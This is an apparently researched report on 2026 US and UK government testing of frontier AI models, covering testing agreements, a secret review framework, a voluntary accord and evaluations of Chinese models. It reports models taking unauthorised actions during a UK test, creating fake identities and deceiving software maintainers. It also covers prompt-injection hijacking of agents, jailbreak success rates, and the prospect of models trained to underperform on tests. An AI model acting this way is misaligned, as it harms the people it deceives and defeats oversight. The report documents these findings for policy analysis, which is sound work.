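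The benefit of signing that grew most for Meta during 2026 was probably reputational. Before May, a company without an agreement attracted little attention because most developers did not have one. By late June, Meta's absence was itself news. Signing would have ended that story with little visible downside, so it is more surprising that Meta had apparently not signed by December. Either the company found some of the terms more burdensome than outsiders can see, or it did not mind the bad publicity much.

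### What a 30-day wait could cost

People at AI companies have complained since at least 2024 that government tests cause delays, though Meta has not publicly given lost time as the reason for its own delay. Time matters a great deal in this market, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much a developer could lose.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the leading model kept its place for a median of 49 days. Suppose a developer has finished a model that would take the lead, and a competitor will overtake it 49 days later. If the developer delays release for 30 days while officials test the model, it leads for only 19 days and loses about 60% of its time at the top. Half of all leads are shorter than the median, and a 30-day delay would eliminate any shorter than 30 days.

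However, few developers would do nothing for 30 days. After training a model, a company usually has to run its own safety tests, set up computers to serve customers and try the product with a few early users. If 20 of the 30 days overlap with this work, the review delays the release by only 10 days. The table shows how the result depends on overlap and on what competitors do.

| Situation | Days in the lead | Change |
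|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 49 | None |
| The developer waits 30 days and competitors do not | 19 | 61% shorter |
| The same, but 20 days overlap with launch preparation | 39 | 20% shorter |
| Everyone waits 30 days | 49, starting 30 days later | None |
| Competitors wait 30 days and the developer does not | 79 | 61% longer |

If every company waits, none falls behind the others. Customers get each new model a month later, and the company starts earning income from it a month later. The delays don't add up from one model to the next, because a company can build its next model while officials test the last one. But companies that take part can still fall behind those that don't, and Chinese competitors such as Moonshot AI have no reason to wait for an American review.

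When testing overlaps with development, testers who start early may examine a version that the developer later changes, so their findings may not fully apply to the released model. Starting later makes the findings more relevant but leaves the developer less time to fix problems before the planned launch. To address this, Anthropic has given testers access at several stages, which requires more staff time from both sides.

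Two facts make the calculation less useful for explaining Meta's behaviour. First, Muse Spark was not the leading model. It scored 47 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 56 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A company in that position has no lead to lose, although a delay could still hurt because its model would have to compete with newer ones. Google announced a new model on the same day as Muse Spark 1.3, and Anthropic and OpenAI also made announcements that week.

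Second, the 30 days come from the June order, not from CAISI's agreements. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the agreement offered to Meta contains a minimum testing period. The five signatories may not have to wait, in which case Meta would save little time by staying out. The time argument is stronger for Meta's future models than for those it released in 2026. Meta described Muse Spark as the first step towards larger models (Fortune, 2026), and one of those might outperform competitors' models.

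### Why pressure on the last firm grows

Meta's position became harder in May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI. Meta could no longer say that it was doing what most of the industry did. By the usual count of major developers, only Meta's signature was now missing, so it made sense for officials to concentrate on Meta.

Meta's competitors also have a reason to care, because if a review delays their releases, a company outside the scheme can use that month to catch up or extend its lead. There is no public evidence that any of the five lobbied the government to bring Meta in, but they would benefit if it joined. Officials would take their complaints about delay less seriously if every competitor faced the same delay.

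By the same arithmetic, a developer gains the most from staying out when all its competitors wait, as the last row of the table shows. Participation is therefore least stable when nearly every developer has joined, unless something other than goodwill keeps the last company in. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but officials can offer help, apply public pressure or threaten to use other laws.

Meta seems to have withstood this pressure. Drecksler (2026) says in *Trump administration presses Meta to submit AI models for government safety review*, a newsletter summary of the Times story, that Meta's policy team was negotiating terms with the Commerce Department in June. A company in talks can answer each new question by saying that it intends to sign. Meta took part in the August discussions at the White House and signed the accord in September, which let it show cooperation without giving CAISI access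 to a model.

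## August to December 2026: an unpublished framework, a public accord and a dispute over British testing

Officials finished the August framework, the rules for the review in the June order, by their deadline of 1 August. The White House announced this on 3 August but would not disclose what the rules contained, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The meeting at the White House on 4 August was about how the review would work in practice. Nearly everything outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended that meeting or knew about the policy.

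Their accounts broadly agree but conflict on how early the largest developers saw the text. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On the day of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans, who said those three companies and Meta had not yet seen any details. Perhaps the companies had seen an early version but not the final one. This matters to smaller competitors because a company that comments on a draft can shape the rules everyone else has to follow.

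### The meeting of 4 August

The companies were due to meet the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). They sent staff rather than chief executives. Nolan's Fortune newsletter, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the participants, and a Fortune headline adds Microsoft. Neither mentions xAI or Amazon. A person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

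Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Her account mentions no signed document, and the review is voluntary, so the companies seem to have accepted a procedure without promising to submit any particular model. They also don't have to say whether they have used it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell from the list of participants how many models the government has reviewed. CAISI's testing agreements are a separate scheme, and Meta did not get one by accepting the framework.

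OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained that the government reviewed models inconsistently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. In June, before settling on a procedure, the administration had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 under export law and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Partly because of such complaints, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a new body that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely police themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested something similar. In August it was unclear whether Bessent's proposal would become part of the framework.

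### Which models the framework covers

According to the reports Nolan summarises, the framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that present a national security risk. Her source said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk".

These definitions could decide who takes part. If "state of the art" means only the one or two best models at any time, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 would not qualify, because it did far worse than its competitors in hacking tests. If it means any large developer's newest flagship, Muse Spark would probably qualify. The White House pledge of July 2023 left a similar gap for companies that were catching up.

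"National security risk" is just as vague. It could include help with biological weapons, which the June order's threshold does not. But Khaleej Times reported that on 3 August a White House official described the finished tests as measuring hacking capabilities, so the scheme may still cover only hacking.

Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want a version as close to launch as possible rather than an early checkpoint saved partway through training. The findings will then apply to the product customers receive, but the developer will have little time to act on them. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, but a problem that required retraining could take much longer to fix than the review took.

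Several parts of the administration will share the reviewing, so developers may deal with more offices than they expected when they signed with CAISI.

### How the government would hold a model

Submitted models are to be kept in high-security environments that log access in detail. Nolan also quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes this to mean that the developer's own employees would lose some or all access to their newest model while officials examined it.

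If she is right, the framework is stricter than its voluntary status suggests. AI companies use unreleased models for their own work, sometimes for months, and many proposals for regulating AI don't cover this use because they apply only from release. The Hugging Face breach showed why such use matters, since it involved an unreleased OpenAI model. But a company that relies on its best model to write code and run experiments would have to go without it for up to a month, which would hurt the company much more than a delayed launch. It could avoid this by not volunteering.

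The phrase could also refer to government employees, which would make it an ordinary precaution against leaks. That reading better fits the rest of the description, which is about secure storage and access logs. Neither reading can be confirmed without the text.

### The omission of open-weight models

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy had told Politico the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Nolan's sources described the same omission a day later, though less definitely.

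The exemption for open-weight models makes a difference only when a model is both state of the art and a national security risk. Review before release would be most valuable for this kind of model, because the developer could not withdraw it afterwards. One possible justification for the exemption is that open-weight models were less capable than the best American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues point out. But a model that was behind the leaders would already fail the "state of the art" condition, so officials would not need a separate exemption for it.

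Such a model seemed close. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in some fields at a fraction of the price. On 3 August, Alibaba unveiled a model that it claimed matched Anthropic's. Nolan notes that the exemption leaves the Chinese models that worry Washington most out of the review. This probably changes little in practice, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to give American security officials an unreleased model under any rules. The exemption matters more for American developers such as Meta, which released the open-weight Muse Glimmer later in August and, if the reports are accurate, had no obligation even in principle to offer it for review.

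American companies that work with open weights had mixed reactions to the exemption. Some did not know whether they could still submit a model, or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". Others expected the exemption to help companies that were catching up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

The fear that customers will treat a review as approval seems plausible for some of them, such as banks or hospitals, which have to justify their choice of supplier. The risk would be smaller if the government published its findings, because customers could see what a review had established. If the results stay unpublished, a company could advertise that it had taken part and let customers assume its model had passed.

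### Complaints about secrecy

Semafor pointed out that smaller developers that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to opt in without having read the rules. They also could not find out which "trusted partners" would get the most powerful models early. Early access is commercially valuable, particularly to security firms, so the list also affects companies that do not develop AI models.

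Advocates of both stricter and lighter AI regulation criticised the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan objected to leaving oversight with the national security agencies and is co-sponsoring a bill to put it under civilian control.

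*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, makes the most developed argument. It says that an outside evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims that its model is safe. If nobody knows the criteria or the evaluators, the public must trust the government and the company, and the evaluation adds little. People could suspect that a company passed because of its political connections or, as some did over Fable 5, that officials had stopped a model for reasons other than safety.

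The administration has said little publicly about why it is keeping the framework private. The June order lets officials classify the testing process, and there are good reasons to do so. A published list of hacking tests and scores could show attackers which models to use and for what. Developers could also train a model to do badly on known tests, keeping it below the threshold while preserving most of its abilities.

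These arguments are better reasons to hide the tests than to hide everything else. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary accepts that some details should stay classified but argues that there is no reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the meaning of "state of the art". According to Constantin, officials classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, so they apparently did not consider the rest of the text a national security secret. They could have published it with the sensitive parts removed.

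The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

### The accord's four layers

The White House was much more open about its next initiative. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but this is the same document. It fits on one page and is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers:

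- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor

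The accord is broader than most earlier commitments because its controls must operate during training, when the public has no access to the model. They address the kind of accident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that summer. Some of the accord only describes existing practice, though. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams.

A company can sign the accord without agreeing to government testing. None of the accord's four layers gives CAISI, the NSA or any other agency access to a model. The company hires its own auditor, who reports to its board. CAISI tests what a model can do, for example by asking a version with reduced safeguards to break into a computer. An auditor under the accord instead checks whether the company's controls work properly, and a company could pass that check without knowing how much its model would help someone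 build a weapon.

The auditor could still learn things that a government tester would miss, because testers who see a finished model for 30 days cannot tell how the company handled it during the previous six months of training. The two checks would work best together, but the accord requires only one.

Crowell & Moring also see an antitrust risk in the signatories' promise to meet regularly to set standards, since competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. This risk might make the signatories cautious about setting any standard that slows a release. The accord says that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time", but it does not call for immediate legislation.

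### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon are the most obvious companies missing from the accord. Neither Duball nor Crowell & Moring explains why. The accord was probably not meant only for companies whose main business is developing AI models, because Nvidia, best known for its chips, signed it. The text also refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", which would cover Microsoft and Amazon, since both sell access to advanced models.

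The accord is a poor guide to who accepts government testing, as Microsoft's absence in particular shows. The table compares the accord with the two review schemes.

| Company | CAISI agreement announced by June 2026 | Named at the 4 August meeting | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
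| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | No |

A news report that lists only the accord's signatories would therefore make Meta look more open to government review than Microsoft, when the opposite is true.

### The December timetable

For two months the accord had no public deadlines. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies were carrying out their promises. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), a Singapore broadcaster:

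- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It is also to announce how it will put in place controls that stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. Its board committee is also to meet by then to review the company's compliance with the accord.

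The accord is easier to check because it sets dates, such as 1 January for having an auditor. But the White House statement is weaker on board committee meetings, which it says companies "will aim to" hold on time.

The order of the steps is also awkward. Companies must hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin work without knowing what to measure the company against. Unless a company finishes its standards before the deadline, its board committee will have no time to check whether the controls meet them, and the committee's first review can cover little more than plans.

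The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. The six sets could differ in strictness, so a favourable audit at one company might not mean the same as one at another. The signatories' regular meetings might reduce these differences, subject to the antitrust problem. CNA's summary of the statement does not mention publishing the audits or giving them to the government.

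### Which developers give Britain early access

Testing by UK AISI is voluntary, so it depends on developers for early access to models. Almost all of the most advanced models come from American companies, and in September 2026 it became clear that the American government could influence whether those companies cooperated with UK AISI.

The institute's relations with developers had improved greatly since the dispute of 2024. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it had strong relationships with all the leading developers and still received "some of the world's most capable models" before release, citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example. Microsoft had signed an agreement with the institute in May. Anthropic had let it attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and Google had given it Gemini Ultra before release more than two years earlier.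 Ministers will not say whether Meta and xAI have also given it unreleased models, and de Zoete's statement does not establish that they have.

He also acknowledged an exception, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not given the institute. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible.

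### The American request

A likely reason emerged in late September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

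A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. If a new model can find weaknesses in widely used software, the government would want to repair its own computers before more people had the model. The official also said, according to Mint, that the developers were American and that the White House treated every new frontier model this way. Those remarks are harder to reconcile with 2024, when CAISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 during the same period and NIST presented their cooperation as a strength.

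The request also did not necessarily prevent British testing before release. Britain could still receive a model after the Americans had finished with it, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra. But the August framework would make that difficult. If American officials receive a nearly finished model and keep it for up to 30 days, the company may be ready to launch when they return it. British testers would then have to ask for a further delay or start after the public had access, so a rule that Americans test first could often leave Britain testing too late to influence the release.

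The request was not an order. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's story, says the companies had to choose between withholding models from an institute that had long had privileged access and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had particular reason to avoid another dispute after the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would also have applied to British testers.

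### Which models the request affected

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the reports clearly identify as withheld. Politico does not say that the request caused this, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company's own explanation was that only American organisations had any access to the model. Anthropic may have imposed that restriction because the government wanted it to, but the published evidence does not settle this.

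Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, though Mint and enikos.gr name only Mythos 5.1. It was known only that other models could be withheld, as the headline says. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI and did not comment on what it would do next.

Even one missing model was a serious loss for Britain. Anthropic's Mythos models had prompted much of the American government's concern about hacking, and UK AISI had recently learned things about them that others had not. In July it tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and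 deceived people who maintained software there. The institute said that a few connected behaviours accounted for all 19.

The same episode could also have made American officials more cautious, since UK AISI's own tests had let the models reach outsiders. The institute responded by building new network controls and a system for monitoring tests in real time. No American official publicly cited the incident as a reason for the request, and American companies had made similar mistakes.

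The British government played down the dispute. It said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week promoting the institute as a leader in international AI safety. He wanted a single set of global principles, an idea Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme".

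### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request, which officials in both countries had confirmed.

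If the report is right, the restriction ended less than three weeks after it became public. But the reversal did not oblige anyone to share a model, and it is unclear from the Reuters summary whether Anthropic then gave the institute Mythos 5.1. There is also no sign of a written agreement between the two governments that would prevent another request. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it now needs the developer to consent and, in effect, Washington not to object. Its experience and larger budget help with this only if the companies and the White House find its work useful.

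### CAISI without a permanent director

The American request gave more responsibility to the government with the smaller testing institute. CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* gives a consistent figure for UK AISI's annual budget, about £66 million, or roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The comparison somewhat understates American capacity because CAISI can use experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's budget is still small for an office that has agreements with five of the world's largest AI developers.

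The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. After the administration dismissed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall ran it for three months and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, took over as acting head. He had reportedly already spent several weeks considering candidates for the permanent post, but by 8 November nobody had filled it. Raman therefore led the centre during the disputes over the August framework and British testing while also running NIST, a much larger agency.

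These problems matter more because testing is getting harder. Many new models can act as agents, and there is still no standard way to test how safely an agent behaves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether it had booked the right one, but a tester has to examine every step the agent took to find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way. This takes more time and skilled staff than marking answers to questions, and CAISI is short of money for both.

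OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre would test OpenAI's models. The company wants predictable reviews, and an office with few staff is likely to be slow. OpenAI may also prefer the Commerce Department's specialists to the security agencies that lead the review under the June order.

### The end of published evaluations

CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The timing fits the earlier report that the administration told it in June to stop. NIST was still asking for comments in November on a draft guide to measuring uplift, so the halt seems to apply more to CAISI's findings about particular models than to its testing methods.

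This has made developers the main source of public information about CAISI's tests. They can choose which findings to mention, and readers of a system card have no independent report to compare it with. In 2024 the two institutes published their own account of testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the finding that jailbreaks routinely defeated its safeguards. The public would now probably learn of a similar weakness only if the developer disclosed it.

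### Closer ties to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff and did not publicly identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that he announced on 4 October, and to a report on AI risks that he had requested from his science advisers.

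Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the public needs nonpartisan experts to make decisions about such powerful technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, was more concerned about the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Toh argued that their involvement turns AI safety into a matter of secret executive decisions, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

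Others argue that closer ties could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because by the autumn the White House was making many of the important decisions. One of its offices had asked companies to withhold models from Britain, and on 9 October its new task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. CAISI has the technical knowledge such decisions need, but the June order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. If CAISI's experts could speak directly to the people in charge, their findings might have more influence.

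The centre was never fully independent. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints. In June that secretary restricted Fable 5, although Anthropic says CAISI's testers thought highly of the model's safeguards. Reporting to the White House would add to the political pressure the centre already faced.

An informal arrangement does not give CAISI a larger budget, a director or a legal basis, all of which would make it stronger, and the White House can end the arrangement without telling anyone. The danger of political interference is also greater while CAISI publishes no results. If its reports were public, outside researchers could repeat some of the tests and notice when a conclusion did not match the evidence. Without public reports, even the companies that took part would find it hard to tell whether the White House had softened a finding before it reached them.

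## Testing models whose developers have not agreed

Governments can test some models without the developer's agreement once the public has access to them. For example, anyone can download Meta's Muse Glimmer, and software developers can use Muse Spark 1.1 over the internet. Most of the models CAISI has examined this way are Chinese. President Trump's AI Action Plan made examining Chinese models one of CAISI's tasks, and the Chinese developers have no known agreements with CAISI.

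### Downloading a model or using it as a customer

Open weights give testers the most freedom. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the Beijing company's model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so the company could not watch the tests or change the model partway through. Testers who have the weights can also study a model's inner workings or retrain it to stop refusing requests.

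Testers who have no agreement with the developer of a closed model can only send the model requests, as any customer can, with the company's filters on. The company can see those requests, and it can close the account or change the model without notice.

CAISI warned that tests run through a company's own service might give different results, particularly for safeguards. A company can add filters to the copy it hosts, which people who download the model do not get. CAISI's results are therefore more useful to a business that wants to run GLM-5.2 itself than to someone using Z.ai's website.

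The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party requested documents from three companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records. Such records can show how American businesses use the models, but a food delivery company like DoorDash has little reason to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

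| What testers can get | Downloaded weights | Public service | Testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests after release | Yes | Yes, with filters on | Yes |
| Tests the developer cannot watch | Yes | No | Depends on the terms |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Testers can make one | No | Developer can supply one, even of a closed model |
| Access before release | No | No | Yes |
| Information on training | Only what is public | Only what is public | If the developer shares it |
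| Fixes before launch | No | No | If the developer chooses to make them |

CAISI seems to have needed American developers' help even to evaluate a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It compared the model's abilities with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get those versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI presumably provided them. With the safeguards on, the American models might have refused some tasks and scored lower, which would have made GLM-5.2 look closer to them than it was.

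### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model matched DeepSeek's performance at a 35% lower cost on average.

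The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models as agents and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results matter more for a business choosing a model than for assessing the risk of misuse, because a skilled user can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

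Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and objected that there was no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft. That is a fair response to the political message, but NIST's summary did not report finding any of those things, and the weaknesses it described could result from careless safety training. CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick, calling the results preliminary and acknowledging "methodological limitations" in its measurements (MeriTalk, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*).

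In December 2025, CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released in November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement varied by benchmark. Kimi scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, but both scored 40.0% on another. GPT-5 scored higher on both, with 65.6% and 73.5%, but Kimi narrowly beat it on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

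CAISI also asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English, so testers working only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### The eight-month estimate

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The developer's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. On one of those two, which involves rewriting a software tool in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were within three points of each other on the three mathematics benchmarks.

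Private benchmarks are useful because a developer may have trained its model on public ones, even by accident. However, outsiders can't check the questions.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing, to convert these scores into a lag in months. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the models' successes and failures.

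On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The lag is the time since an American model reached a similar level. This figure is an average of five equally weighted subjects, so it doesn't show how close V4 Pro was in mathematics or how far behind it was in hacking.

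The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and argued that it showed a widening gap while an independent index showed a steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, because the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among its tasks. But some of CAISI's results favoured China. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after reporting in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more.

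CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 was also mixed. The public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the model all failed. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks for no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The safeguard comparison was slightly unequal because CAISI tested the American models with all the filters their customers get, but tested GLM-5.2 with none added, as if a business had downloaded it and used it unchanged. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights and could have tried to remove its trained refusals, but left them in place. The results therefore show how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone, while a capable attacker could also try to remove the refusals.

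### UK AISI's study of open-weight models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) separately measured the gap between open-weight and closed models, for hacking only. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

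The study had two parts. In one, models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically trained beginners to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. In the other, they attacked simulated computer networks. The main example, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and each model got ten attempts at it.

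The institutes' estimates for the two models are:

| Model | CAISI, all subjects | CAISI, hacking | UK AISI, short tasks | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | No separate figure | 5 months | More than 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's results as political. The British headline fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. That model did worse on "The Last Ones" than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it came out.

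UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from a study of hacking. For instance, GLM-5.2's short lag in hacking does not show that its lag in biology is equally short. The institute also said the results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had not tried to get the best possible performance out of the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. On the other hand, nobody was defending the simulated networks, which made them easier to attack.

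Price also affects the threat. At advertised rates, a full-length attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although each attempt would probably get less far.

### Kimi K3 and later models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes tested it together after the launch and published their findings on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not explain how they gained access, but says the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

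Kimi K3 was tested on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their score as 76.2%. In 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

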